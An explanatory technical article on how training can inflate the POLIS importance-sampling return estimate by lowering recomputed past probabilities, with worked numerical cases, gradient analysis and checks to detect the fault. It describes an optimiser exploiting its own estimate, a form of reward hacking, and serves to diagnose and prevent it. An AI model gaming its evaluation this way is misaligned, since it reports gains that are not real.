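# How an optimiser can inflate an importance-weighted return estimate by lowering the probability of past behaviour, and how to detect it

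## Estimating a new policy's return from old data

A learning system can estimate how well a new policy would do by reweighting the rewards that older policies earned. The divisor in each weight is the older policies' probability of taking the logged action. If training can change this divisor, an optimiser can raise the estimate without improving the new policy, by making rewarded past actions look improbable.

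Liotet, Vidaich and colleagues described this failure in *Lifelong Hyper-Policy Optimization with Multiple Importance Sampling Regularization* (2021) while designing POLIS, a reinforcement learning algorithm for agents whose environment keeps changing. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its return is the total reward expected from following it, often with later rewards given less weight. Logged data are the situations, actions and rewards recorded under earlier policies. An off-policy estimate uses data from other policies to estimate a policy's return.

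People want such estimates when a trial run would be expensive or dangerous. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (Bossens and Thomas, 2022) lists surgery, diabetes treatment and trading among its examples. A plain average of the logged rewards measures the old policy, so it can't be used to evaluate the new one. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) describes logs as biased and incomplete, because they over-represent the actions that the old policy favoured and hold no feedback on the actions it passed over.

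### The identity for one action

In a simple example, a website's old policy shows headline A to 20 of every 100 visitors and headline B to the other 80. Headline A earns a reward of 1 per visitor and B earns 0.5, so the average reward in the log is 0.6. A new policy would show A to 60 of every 100 visitors and B to the other 40. Its true average reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the task is to estimate that number from the old log.

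Write $\pi(a)$ for the new policy's probability of action $a$, $b(a)$ for the old policy's, and $r(a)$ for the average reward. Then

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) \;=\; \sum_a b(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}\,r(a).$$

The left side is the new policy's expected reward. The right side multiplies and divides each term by $b(a)$, which leaves the value unchanged but turns the sum into an average over actions that the old policy took. This is the importance-sampling identity, an old statistical method. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) applied it to reinforcement learning. The ratio $\pi(a)/b(a)$, called the importance weight, is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

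The old policy showed headline A a third as often as the new one would, so each showing of A gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. Each showing of B gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The reweighted log gives (20 × 3 × 1 + 80 × 0.5 × 0.5)/100 = 0.8, which is the correct value. The weights average (20 × 3 + 80 × 0.5)/100 = 1. In general, the expected value of the mean weight is $\sum_a b(a)\,\pi(a)/b(a) = \sum_a \pi(a) = 1$ whenever the past probabilities are the true ones and the old policy could have taken every action open to the new one.

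### When the estimate is unbiased

An estimate is unbiased if its average over all the logs the old policy could have produced equals the true return. For the reweighted average, this requires that the old policy could have taken every action the new one might take, that the probabilities used for the old policy's actions are correct, and that the new policy was chosen without using the same data.

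Suppose the new policy would sometimes show a headline C that the old policy never showed. The log has no entry for C to reweight, so the estimate omits whatever C would earn. Li, Bi and Ding (2026) point out in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* that more logs from the old policy cannot fill such a gap; someone has to collect data there. Precup and colleagues require the old policy to give every action in every situation a probability above zero, which is slightly more than necessary. Even this condition guarantees little in practice. If the old policy showed C once in 10,000 visits and the new one would show it in 60 percent of them, each logged showing of C carries a weight of 6,000.

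Wrong past probabilities cause a different problem, because they distort the weights on entries that are in the log. If headline A's probability is recorded as 0.1 instead of the true 0.2, and B's as 0.9, the weight on A doubles to 6. The estimate is then about 1.38, although no policy on this site can average more than 1.

Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that past probabilities estimated from the log itself often give a smaller mean squared error than the true ones. In the headline example, suppose that by chance the old policy showed A to 25 visitors out of 100. The estimate is 0.94 with the true past probabilities, but 0.8 again with the observed frequencies, 0.25 and 0.75, because these correct for the chance difference between how often each headline was shown and how often it was expected to be. Estimating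 past probabilities afterwards is therefore not a mistake in itself. But this kind of fit depends on how often each action occurred and ignores the rewards, whereas the optimiser in the POLIS failure adjusts past probabilities according to how the change affects the estimated return.

Learning a policy from the data routinely breaks the requirement that the new policy be independent of that data. In *On the Reuse Bias in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Ying, Hao and colleagues (2022) proved that if an algorithm picks whichever policy scores highest on a log, the score is on average at least as high as that policy's real return. Under mild assumptions, even a single, sufficiently small gradient step on the log makes the average score too high. This overestimate includes propensity overfitting, where the learner exploits the fact that weights in a finite log need not average 1. The proofs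 assume that the past probabilities are correct, so the overestimate is separate from any error caused by changing those probabilities, which are the divisors in the weights.

### Sequences of actions

Most agents act many times before the outcome is clear. The probability of a whole trajectory, a run of situations and actions from start to finish, is a product. It starts with the probability of the opening situation, and every step then contributes the policy's probability of its action and the environment's probability of what follows. Divide the trajectory's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and the environment's factors cancel, since they are the same in both. What is left is

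$$w \;=\; \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $H$ the number of steps. The cancellation is most of the method's appeal: nobody needs a model of the environment.

Importance weighting can give the estimate a very high variance. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take each action in some trajectory, that trajectory's weight is about 58 after 10 steps and about 640 million after 50. The weights of other trajectories shrink towards zero just as fast, so the estimate ends up depending on only a few trajectories. Bossens and Thomas bound the variance of an estimate from $n$ trajectories by $\frac{1}{4n}\left(H\, r_{\max}\, \rho_{\max}^{H}\right)^2$, where $H$ is the horizon, $r_{\max}$ the largest reward and $\rho_{\max}$ the largest single-step ratio. They also cite a lower bound that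 is exponential in $H$ under some further assumptions, which matters because an upper bound alone would not prove that the variance grows this fast.

Errors in the past probabilities compound in the same way. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) bounds the resulting bias by a quantity that grows exponentially with the number of steps, and gives an example in which the bias grows that fast. In that example, the old policy chooses actions uniformly at random and the new one always takes the same action. Suppose there are two actions, and the past probability of each action on the path to the reward is estimated as 0.45 instead of the true 0.5. Each step then inflates the weight by a factor of 1/0.9, and 20 steps inflate it more than eightfold.

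Several methods reduce this problem. Precup and colleagues weight each reward only by the ratios up to the time it arrives, since later actions cannot have influenced it. They also consider the self-normalised estimate, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. This introduces some bias, but the estimate often varies less. Current work on language models sometimes does not multiply the ratios together. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an NVIDIA method for training language-model agents, keeps a separate ratio for each token, the fragment of text that counts as one action. This corrects for the difference between the two policies in choosing each token, but not for the old policy having written the text before it. The remaining error grows with the drift between the policies over the whole trajectory.

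### Data from several older policies

When an agent learns as it acts, its log contains actions from many policies. Each action can be weighted by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it, but this is fragile because the same action can get very different weights. Suppose two older policies contributed equal numbers of actions to the log. One showed headline A with probability 0.02 and the other with probability 0.5, and the new policy shows it with probability 0.6. Each time A was shown, it gets a weight of 30 if the first policy chose it and 1.2 if the second did.

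Veach and Guibas (1995), in *Optimally Combining Sampling Techniques for Monte Carlo Rendering*, met this problem in computer graphics, where programs compute the light in a scene by random sampling. Their solution, the balance heuristic, divides by the mixture of all the sources:

$$w(a) \;=\; \frac{\pi(a)}{\sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}\, b_k(a)},$$

where older policy $k$ took $N_k$ of the $N$ logged actions. Every showing of A now has the divisor 0.26 and the weight 2.3, whichever policy was responsible. The formula comes from giving policy $j$ a share $N_j b_j(a)/\sum_k N_k b_k(a)$ of the responsibility for estimating the contribution of action $a$. The shares add up to 1, which keeps the estimate unbiased, and the $b_j(a)$ on top cancels the one in the ordinary weight.

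Veach's thesis chapter *Multiple Importance Sampling* proves that no other unbiased way of combining the samples is much better than the balance heuristic, whose variance exceeds that of the best alternative by at most $\left(\frac{1}{\min_k N_k} - \frac{1}{N}\right)\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the quantity being estimated. The coverage requirement is also easier to meet, because *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) requires only that the average of the older policies cover the new one. *Policy Gradient with Active Importance Sampling* (2024) notes that the weights are bounded if the new policy itself supplied part of the data. If a tenth of the log came from the new policy, the divisor is at least a tenth of the numerator, so no weight can exceed 10.

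The balance heuristic needs more information than the ordinary weight because it uses the probability of each logged action under every older policy, not just the one that chose the action. If a policy came into force after the action, the system could not have logged that policy's probability at the time. It has to compute the probability later, from a saved copy of the policy or from the current model.

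### One set of parameters for yesterday and tomorrow

Liotet and colleagues study an agent with a single unbroken run of experience in an environment that drifts, so its behaviour has to change with time. At each time $t$, the agent draws policy parameters $\theta_t$ from a time-dependent distribution $\nu_\rho(\cdot \mid t)$, called a hyper-policy, and acts using the policy they define. Training adjusts only $\rho$, the parameters of the hyper-policy.

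In their experiments on currency trading and dam management, the hyper-policy is a neural network that takes an encoding of the time and outputs the mean of a normal distribution for $\theta_t$, which determines a simple rule for choosing an action in each situation. Importance sampling therefore treats the draw of $\theta_t$ as the logged action. Its weight is the probability of drawing that same $\theta_t$ at some future time relative to the probability of drawing it at the past times in the log, combined much as in the balance heuristic.

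The same network gives the distribution for last Tuesday and forecasts how the agent will behave next Tuesday, depending on which date it receives as input, and patterns that hold across time can carry over from one to the other. But both distributions depend on the same $\rho$, so an update meant to improve next Tuesday generally shifts the distribution for last Tuesday as well, even though the agent already made last Tuesday's draw using the value $\rho$ had then.

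### Recorded and recomputed probabilities

The system can record a past probability when it takes the action, or recompute that probability later from the model's current parameters. Training can change a recomputed probability but not a recorded one.

Each entry in Swaminathan and Joachims's log holds the input, the action, the feedback and the old policy's probability of that action. Hu and colleagues similarly store the probability of every token a language model generates with the trajectory. They do this because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, so a probability calculated later may differ from the one used to choose the token.

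*RLAX* (2025), a system for training language models on TPUs (Google's AI chips), deliberately discards the probabilities cached during generation. It recomputes them by running the text through a copy of the old policy, set up to match the training software as closely as possible. The copy stays fixed while the new policy trains, so the optimiser can't change the recomputed probabilities any more than it could change stored ones. For the failure described by Liotet and colleagues, they therefore count as recorded probabilities.

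POLIS recomputes the past probabilities with the current $\rho$, and the bound on its bias also takes an average as though the current $\rho$ had produced the log. In the experiments, the agent retrains every 50 steps, with 100 gradient steps each time, on a log of its last 500 or 1,000 steps. After the first of those gradient steps, the divisor uses a $\rho$ from which the agent drew nothing in the log.

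## How lowering past probabilities raises the estimate

### The POLIS estimator

POLIS has to predict future rewards from past ones. At the current time $T$, its log covers the last $\alpha$ steps. Each entry holds the policy parameters $\theta_t$ that the agent drew and the reward $r_t$ that followed. Liotet and colleagues estimate the expected reward at a future time $s$ as

$$\hat r_s \;=\; \sum_t \frac{\nu_\rho(\theta_t\mid s)}{D_t}\;\omega^{T-t}\, r_t, \qquad D_t \;=\; \sum_k \omega^{T-k}\,\nu_\rho(\theta_t\mid k),$$

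where both sums run over the $\alpha$ times in the log.

The fraction is the importance weight. Its numerator is the future probability of $\theta_t$, and its denominator, $D_t$, is the sum of the past probabilities of $\theta_t$. (These are densities because $\theta_t$ is continuous, but the ratio works the same way.) Since $D_t$ is a sum, not an average, the formula doesn't need to divide by the number of entries.

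The constant $\omega$, between 0 and 1, discounts older samples. It appears beside the reward and inside the divisor, so old entries count for less and old hyper-policies contribute less to the mixture. With $\omega = 0.99$, a draw from 100 steps ago counts about 0.37 times as much as the latest one. Discounting is useful because, if the environment changes smoothly, recent rewards are a better guide to the next ones. With $\omega = 1$, the setting in all the POLIS experiments, every entry counts equally and the weights are exactly those of the balance heuristic.

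*Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (2023) describes two popular ways of reusing old data when the environment changes: a sliding window, which keeps only recent data, and exponential decay. POLIS has both, with $\alpha$ as the window and $\omega$ as the decay. A short window gives high variance because it leaves little data, while a long one includes rewards from conditions that no longer hold. The bias bound for POLIS has the same trade-off through the term $\omega/(1-\omega)$, which is 9 for $\omega = 0.9$ and 99 for $\omega = 0.99$.

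To get the return over the next $\beta$ steps, the method adds up the predicted rewards, with a second discount $\gamma$ for rewards that arrive later:

$$\hat J(\rho) \;=\; \sum_t w_t\, r_t, \qquad w_t \;=\; \frac{\omega^{T-t}\,\sum_s \gamma^{\,s-T-1}\,\nu_\rho(\theta_t\mid s)}{D_t},$$

with $s$ running from $T+1$ to $T+\beta$.

If the log is frozen, the draws and rewards in this formula are constants, and so are $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\omega$. Only the values of $\nu_\rho$ can change, both in the numerator and inside $D_t$.

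### Two ways to raise the estimate

Liotet and colleagues point out that an agent can increase $\hat J$ by raising the future probability of draws that earned good rewards, or by lowering their past probability. They want only the increase in future probability, so they add the return over the last $\alpha$ steps to the objective to discourage the other change. Liotet's thesis, *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), repeats the argument with a small correction. It refers to good policies rather than good actions, since a hyper-policy draws policies.

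Both works seem to overgeneralise when they present this as a common weakness of importance-sampling estimators, because most training methods treat the divisor as a constant, which removes any gain from lowering it. *Li²SAO* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, explicitly holds the older policy's probabilities fixed in its derivation when differentiating the new policy. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) also fixes them during optimisation, so only the new policy's probabilities depend on the trainable parameters.

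*Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) presents a different method for changing environments, which has an effect that looks similar. The method estimates how a policy would have performed in each past episode, fits a trend through those estimates and extends it forward. When it forecasts episode 100 from the previous 99, many of those episodes can get negative weights, so the forecast rises if the policy would have done worse in them. But lower estimated performance in the distant past can be part of a rising trend, and a policy on such a trend may really do better next time, whereas lowering a past probability in the POLIS divisor involves no such trend.

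### Four cases on one frozen log

A small example with invented numbers and simple arithmetic shows the size of the problem. It isn't from Liotet and colleagues, who describe the two routes in words.

An agent chooses between a good action, which pays 1, and a bad one, which pays 0. These rewards never change. An older policy chose each action with probability 0.5, and the log holds four entries, two for each action. Let $p$ be the recomputed past probability of the good action and $q$ its future probability. Each good entry then has the weight $q/p$. Each bad entry has the weight $(1-q)/(1-p)$, but its reward is zero, so it adds nothing. The estimate is

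$$\frac{1}{4}\left(2\cdot\frac{q}{p}\cdot 1 \;+\; 2\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-p}\cdot 0\right) \;=\; \frac{q}{2p}.$$

The new policy's true return is $q$, because it earns 1 whenever it picks the good action.

| Case | Past probability $p$ | Future probability $q$ | Estimate $q/(2p)$ | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B: honest gain | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C: false gain | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
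| D: joint decline | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

In case B, training makes the good action more likely in future and leaves its past probability unchanged. The estimate rises to 0.9, which is correct.

In case C, future behaviour is the same as at the start, but the estimate has grown fivefold to 2.5. This is impossible as a true average return, since no action pays more than 1. The good action still makes up half the log's entries, because the agent chose it with probability 0.5. But the recomputed probability of 0.1 implies that the old policy rarely chose it, so the formula scales up each good entry as if many others were missing.

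Case D is easier to overlook. The new policy has become much worse, with a true return of 0.1, but the past probability has fallen in the same proportion. The estimate is still 0.5 because, on this log, it depends only on the ratio of $q$ to $p$. It also stays at 0.5 if $p$ and $q$ both rise to 0.9, even though the policy has improved a great deal.

If the divisor used the recorded probability of 0.5, the estimate would be $q/(2 \times 0.5) = q$, which is correct in all four cases.

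The false gain also has no upper limit. Raising $q$ to its maximum while $p$ stays at 0.5 brings the estimate to 1, but lowering $p$ to 0.01 while $q$ stays at 0.5 brings it to 25, and lowering $p$ to 0.001 brings it to 250.

The example divides by one past probability, whereas POLIS divides by a sum over hundreds of past times. The sum gives some protection against isolated changes. If 500 past times contribute equally, halving the density at one of them reduces the divisor by only 0.1 percent. But one network produces all 500 distributions, so an update to its parameters can shift them together. The density of a normal distribution also falls quickly away from the mean. If the mean starts at a logged draw and moves two standard deviations away, the density at that draw falls by a factor of about 7. The policy in the POLIS trading task has three parameters, and the same shift in all three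 reduces their joint density about 400-fold.

The sign of the rewards also matters. In the POLIS dam task, all rewards are negated costs. Suppose, similarly, that the good action had a reward of 0 and the bad one −1. The estimate would be $-(1-q)/(2(1-p))$. Lowering $p$ from 0.5 to 0.1, with $q$ at 0.5, would raise it from −0.5 to about −0.28, while the true value stayed at −0.5. The false gain now comes from making the bad action look more probable in the past. However far $p$ is lowered, the estimate can't rise above −0.25 while $q$ is 0.5, and it stays within the range of possible rewards.

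### Why the gradient does not favour the honest gain

An optimiser that follows the gradient changes each quantity in proportion to its slope, the rate at which the estimate responds to it. For the estimate $q/(2p)$, the slopes are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial q}\,\frac{q}{2p} = \frac{1}{2p}, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial p}\,\frac{q}{2p} = -\frac{q}{2p^2}.$$

At the start, where both probabilities are 0.5, the partial derivatives with respect to $q$ and $p$ are +1 and −1. Raising $q$ by 0.01 takes the estimate from 0.5 to 0.51, and lowering $p$ by 0.01 has the same effect to within about 0.0002. The gradient does not distinguish the real change in $q$ from the spurious change in $p$.

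The balance ends as soon as $q$ exceeds $p$, because the slope in $p$ is $q/p$ times as steep as the slope in $q$. Lowering $p$ then has the larger effect. Suppose the optimiser can move $p$ and $q$ freely and takes steps of 0.1 times the slope. After one step, $q$ is 0.6 and $p$ is 0.4, which gives an estimate of 0.75 against a true return of 0.6. After two, $q$ is 0.725 and $p$ is about 0.21. The estimate is then 1.71, already more than any policy could earn, and the true return is 0.725. Because the true return also rises, the inflation could be harder to notice than in case C.

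Neural networks usually produce the probability of a discrete action by passing an unbounded number, called a logit, through a curve that flattens out near 0 and 1. This makes the problem worse, because once a policy has nearly learned the right behaviour, raising $q$ further adds little to the estimate, while lowering $p$ keeps increasing it. The slopes of the estimate with respect to the logits of $q$ and $p$ are again equal and opposite at the start, at +0.25 and −0.25. In case B, where $q$ has reached 0.9, they are +0.09 and −0.45.

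In POLIS, $p$ and $q$ aren't free to move separately, because both depend on $\rho$. The relative change in the example's estimate for a small change in $\rho$ is

$$\nabla_\rho \log \frac{q}{2p} \;=\; \nabla_\rho \log q \;-\; \nabla_\rho \log p .$$

An update that raises both probabilities by the same proportion therefore has no effect on the estimate. Suppose the network learns that the good action is good on any date, which raises $q$ to 0.9 and also raises $p$ to 0.7. The estimate is then 0.64, but it would have been 0.9 if the network had made the same improvement only on future dates. On a frozen log, the objective thus discourages generalising across dates, which was one reason to use a single network for all dates.

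In the extreme case, a hyper-policy doesn't depend on the date. Then $p$ always equals $q$, the weights in the full POLIS formula are constant, and $\hat J$ on a frozen log can't change, however much the policy improves. Liotet and colleagues include such a stationary hyper-policy in their comparisons and train it on the past return alone.

### Fresh replays change the expected estimate

So far the log has stayed the same while $p$ changed. Now suppose that the system runs the current model again over the past conditions each time $p$ changes, and computes the estimate from these replays. The good action then turns up with probability $p$ instead of in half the entries. The expected estimate is

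$$p\cdot\frac{q}{p}\cdot 1 \;+\; (1-p)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-p}\cdot 0 \;=\; q .$$

The average over replays is $q$, the true return, whatever the value of $p$. In case C, 1,000 replays would contain the good action about 100 times, each with a weight of 5, for a total of about 500 and an average of about 0.5. The frozen log gives 2.5 because it contains the good action five times as often as a policy with $p = 0.1$ would choose it. In case D, replays would average 0.1, which would show that the return had fallen.

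The cancellation holds only on average, and a small $p$ makes individual estimates vary widely. If $p$ is 0.01 and $q$ is 0.5, a batch of 100 replays has a 37 percent chance of containing no good action, which makes the estimate zero. Each good action in the batch adds 0.5 to the estimate.

### The gradient with and without the sampling term

Since the expected estimate on fresh replays is $q$, its true slope with respect to $p$ is zero. A training program can still compute a different slope. Automatic differentiation, the standard software technique for calculating gradients, takes the sampled actions as given and differentiates whatever formula the program applied to them. When a replay contains the good action, the formula is $q/p$, and its derivative with respect to $p$ is $-q/p^2$. This happens with probability $p$, so the average computed slope is

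$$p\cdot\left(-\frac{q}{p^2}\right) \;=\; -\frac{q}{p}.$$

At the start this is −1, and in case C it is −5. The program pushes $p$ down, and pushes harder as $p$ falls, although doing so can't raise the expected estimate. On fresh replays, the estimate would stay correct on average while the model's behaviour on past dates got steadily worse.

The calculation omits the effect of $p$ on how often the good action appears. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, give the general rule for a quantity $f$ that depends on the parameters $\theta$ and on a random draw $z$ whose distribution also depends on them:

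$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta} \;+\; f\,\frac{\partial \log p(z;\theta)}{\partial\theta}\right].$$

The first term on the right accounts for the change in the formula, and the second, the sampling term, accounts for the change in the draws. In the example, the sampling term is $p \cdot (q/p) \cdot (1/p) = q/p$. Adding it to $-q/p$ gives the correct total of zero.

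Schulman and colleagues also describe a way to make ordinary software include this term: multiply by the probability of the draw, divided by a copy of that probability that the program treats as a constant. If $\bar p$ is the constant copy, the weight on the good action becomes

$$\frac{p}{\bar p}\cdot\frac{q}{p} \;=\; \frac{q}{\bar p}.$$

The trainable $p$ has dropped out, leaving a constant in the divisor. So when a single older policy supplied the data, including the sampling term produces the same update as holding the past probability fixed, as *Li²SAO* and *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* do.

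Leaving out the sampling term is a fairly common programming error. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found it in published methods for training language models, and suggest that it may affect the open-source projects TRL and Open Instruct. These methods penalise a model for moving away from a reference model, using the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A popular sample-based estimate of the divergence includes the reference model's probability of a text divided by the trained model's probability of it. Because the samples come from the trained model, this ratio averages 1 however the model changes, so the true gradient of that average is zero. Differentiating the ratio on fixed samples gives a nonzero gradient instead. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same result for single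 tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) explains that using the divergence estimate directly as a training loss captures only the change in the formula, while adding it to the reward captures the sampling term.

The probability in the denominator rises or falls depending on the program's objective. Language-model training minimises the ratio, which raises the trained model's probability and happens to pull the model towards the reference. A program maximising the POLIS estimate would instead lower the past probabilities of rewarded draws. Even if every reward were 1, leaving nothing to learn, the incomplete gradient would be the gradient of the KL divergence between the future and past policies, so following it uphill would drive the two policies apart.

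The practical effect of the error varies. When Tang and Munos trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, the estimate containing the ratio performed about as well as a correct one, probably because the model stayed close to its reference. When they trained a model of the same size to imitate one with 70 billion parameters, the two started far apart, and the faulty version did little to reduce the divergence it was meant to minimise. These experiments didn't involve recomputed past probabilities under logged rewards, so they don't show how quickly POLIS would go wrong. But they suggest that the missing term matters most when two distributions are far apart, which is also where $q/p$ is large.

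### The full gradient in POLIS

Liotet and colleagues derive the gradient of $\hat J$ in Appendix A.1 of their paper, and the thesis moves it into the main text. With $w_t$ again as the factor that multiplies $r_t$ in $\hat J$, it is

$$\nabla_\rho \hat J \;=\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\, w_t\, \nabla_\rho \log\left(\frac{\sum_s \nu_\rho(\theta_t\mid s)}{\sum_k \omega^{T-k}\,\nu_\rho(\theta_t\mid k)}\;\nu_\rho(\theta_t\mid t)\right)\right].$$

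(The derivation omits the discount $\gamma$, which is 1 in the experiments.) The logarithm of the product splits into three parts. The sum over future times pushes future probabilities up, and the sum over past times pushes past ones down. The last factor, $\nu_\rho(\theta_t \mid t)$, is the sampling term, which pushes up the probability of $\theta_t$ at the time when the agent drew it. Without this factor, nothing in the gradient of $\hat J$ would oppose the downward push on past probabilities.

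This formula averages over draws from the current hyper-policy, so it gives the right gradient for fresh replays. On a frozen log, it is no longer the gradient of the estimate that the program calculates. In the four-case example, it would still stop the direct push on $p$, but it wouldn't correct the estimate. If $p$ reached 0.1 as a side effect of some other change, the estimate from the log would still be 2.5.

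Even on fresh replays, the downward and upward pushes in POLIS cancel fully only if a given policy earns the same on every past date. This is because, for each possible $\theta$, the expected estimate uses an average of what that policy would have earned on the past dates, weighted by the hyper-policy's probability of drawing $\theta$ on each date (Appendix A.5, in the proof of the bias bound). Training can therefore raise the expected estimate by shifting those probabilities towards dates on which that policy would have earned more.

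To see how large this effect could be, suppose that the good action paid 1 on Monday but 0 on Tuesday, and that the bad action always pays 0. With past probabilities $p_M$ and $p_T$ for the good action and $\omega = 1$, the expected estimate for Wednesday is

$$q\cdot\frac{p_M}{p_M+p_T}.$$

If the two past probabilities are equal, the estimate is $q/2$. Lowering $p_T$ towards zero raises it towards $q$, without changing what the agent will do on Wednesday. With fresh replays, this false gain is limited because an average of past rewards can't exceed the largest of them, which rules out values like the 2.5 in case C. The bias bound limits the gain further if the environment and the hyper-policy change slowly. Both limits assume fresh draws, so neither applies to a frozen log.

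In the experiments, Liotet and colleagues replayed the last $\alpha$ steps 100 times before each gradient step. The agent's actions don't affect the exchange rate or the rainfall, so the program could keep those histories and rerun only the agent's part. Liotet and colleagues explain that the replays provide the gradient of the past return without importance sampling, but they don't say whether they computed $\hat J$ from the replays too or from the agent's original draws. With replays and the full gradient, only the limited gain from drift would remain in expectation. With the original draws in a frozen log, the estimate could rise without limit, as in case C, unless the other terms in the objective prevented it.

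## Finding out whether training can change the past probabilities

Whether a training program can produce this false gain depends on where it gets the divisor in each importance weight. Two checks on a frozen log usually show whether it can. The first is to compute the divisor for a logged action that earned a nonzero reward, run one training step, and compute the divisor again. If it has changed, training can change the past probability. The second is to treat the future probability as a constant and compute the estimate's gradient by automatic differentiation. If that gradient isn't zero, each update pushes the divisor in whichever direction raises the estimate. Both checks are necessary because a divisor can change without receiving any gradient of its own.

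| Source of the divisor | Is the false gain open? | What the system must store | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded when the agent acted | No | One probability per logged action | Mistakes in the record |
| Saved copy of the old parameters | No | Each version that produced data | Numerical differences, or the wrong version |
| Current parameters, gradient blocked | Only as a side effect | Nothing extra | The divisor drifts away from the truth |
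| Current parameters, gradient flowing | Yes | Nothing extra | Unlimited inflation on a frozen log with positive rewards |
| Separate model fitted to the log by likelihood | No | Nothing extra | Bias if the model fits badly |
| Model fitted jointly with the policy objective | Yes | Nothing extra | Inflation that the likelihood term only partly restrains |

### Probabilities recorded when the agent acted

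If the divisor uses the recorded probability of 0.5, the estimate $q/(2p)$ from the four-case example becomes $q$. Training may still change the probability the model would assign to past actions, but this no longer affects the estimate.

When each action came from a single older policy and the weight divides by that policy's probability alone, the method needs very little storage. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* uses this arrangement and points out that the system can discard the old policies as long as it keeps the actions and the probabilities with which they were chosen. The paper's gradient formula differentiates only the numerator of the weight.

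Training can exploit errors in the recorded probabilities even though it can't change them. Suppose action A gives a return of 1, action B gives 0.9, and the old policy chose each half the time, but the log records B's probability as 0.4. The expected estimate is then $q_A + 1.125\,q_B$, where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the future probabilities, so training would favour B, the worse action. Unlike the false gain from a recomputed divisor, this one is bounded, because the expected estimate can't exceed 1.125.

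Records can also become attached to the wrong actions. In language-model training, a system that saves only the finished text has to split it into tokens again later, and the new split may not match the original. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a language model trained for programming and other long tasks, describes a gateway that avoids this problem by recording the exact tokens during generation.

### Saved copies of older parameters

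A system that didn't store the probabilities can recompute them from a fixed copy of the policy that acted, as *RLAX* does, and training still can't inflate the estimate by lowering them. But if the program creates a second name for the same parameters in memory instead of copying them, the "old" policy changes with every update, which the check before and after a training step would reveal.

The timing of the copy also matters. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a language-model training system that keeps the previous iteration's weights by copying the current weights into the old model just before each update. If it copied them just after, the old and current models would be identical, and the divisor would come from a policy that hadn't produced the data.

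This takes a lot of memory and time when the log spans many versions of a large model. Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, compared ways of recovering the training software's own probabilities under old versions. For a model with 30 billion parameters, saved snapshots needed about 76 GB of CPU memory, and each switch between versions took about 14 seconds. A separate model used only to compute old probabilities made training about 7 percent faster or 7 percent slower, depending on how they divided the hardware. They also describe interrupting text generation before each update so that the outgoing version can compute the probabilities while it is still loaded. This avoids storing old weights, but the generators have to stop.

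### Recording a mixture takes more work

POLIS divides by a sum over past hyper-policies, so one recorded number per draw isn't enough. The correct divisor for the draw $\theta_t$ would be

$$D_t^{\text{rec}} \;=\; \sum_k \omega^{T-k}\,\nu_{\rho_k}(\theta_t\mid k),$$

where $\rho_k$ is the value that $\rho$ had when the agent acted at time $k$. The formula in Liotet and colleagues has the current $\rho$ in every term instead.

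With a log of 500 steps, the recorded version needs the density of each of the 500 draws under each of the 500 past distributions, or 250,000 values. With 1,000 steps, it needs a million. The system can reuse most of these values as the log moves forward. After another 50 steps, it must evaluate the 50 new draws under all 500 distributions and the 450 remaining draws under the 50 new distributions, a total of 47,500 values.

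For POLIS itself, this still takes little storage or computation. Each past distribution is normal, so the system only has to save its mean and standard deviation. In the trading task, which has three policy parameters, that means six numbers per step. The system can then calculate the past densities with the usual formula for a normal distribution, without keeping any old networks.

Saving only the mean is not enough if training can change the standard deviation, as the POLIS design allows. Suppose there is one policy parameter and one past distribution, and a logged draw lies at the future mean and one standard deviation from the past mean. Its weight is about 1.6. If training halves the standard deviation and the program uses the new value in both the numerator and the denominator, the weight rises to 7.4. If the denominator kept the old standard deviation, the weight would rise only to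 3.3. This smaller rise is correct, because the future distribution has become more concentrated around the draw.

For a large language model, each entry in the mixture requires running an old version of the model over a logged text. *DORA* (2026) describes a system for training on text from several model versions. The system divides each text's probability under the current model by its probability under the version that generated it. This uses recorded probabilities instead of rerunning old versions, but it loses the balance heuristic's protection against very unequal weights.

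### Current parameters, with the gradient blocked or flowing

If the program recomputes the past probabilities from the current parameters, it can still treat them as constants when differentiating. Programmers call this a stop-gradient, and the usual command for it in the machine-learning library PyTorch is `detach`. In the four-case example, the stop-gradient makes the computed slope with respect to $p$ zero, so the program no longer lowers $p$ to raise the estimate.

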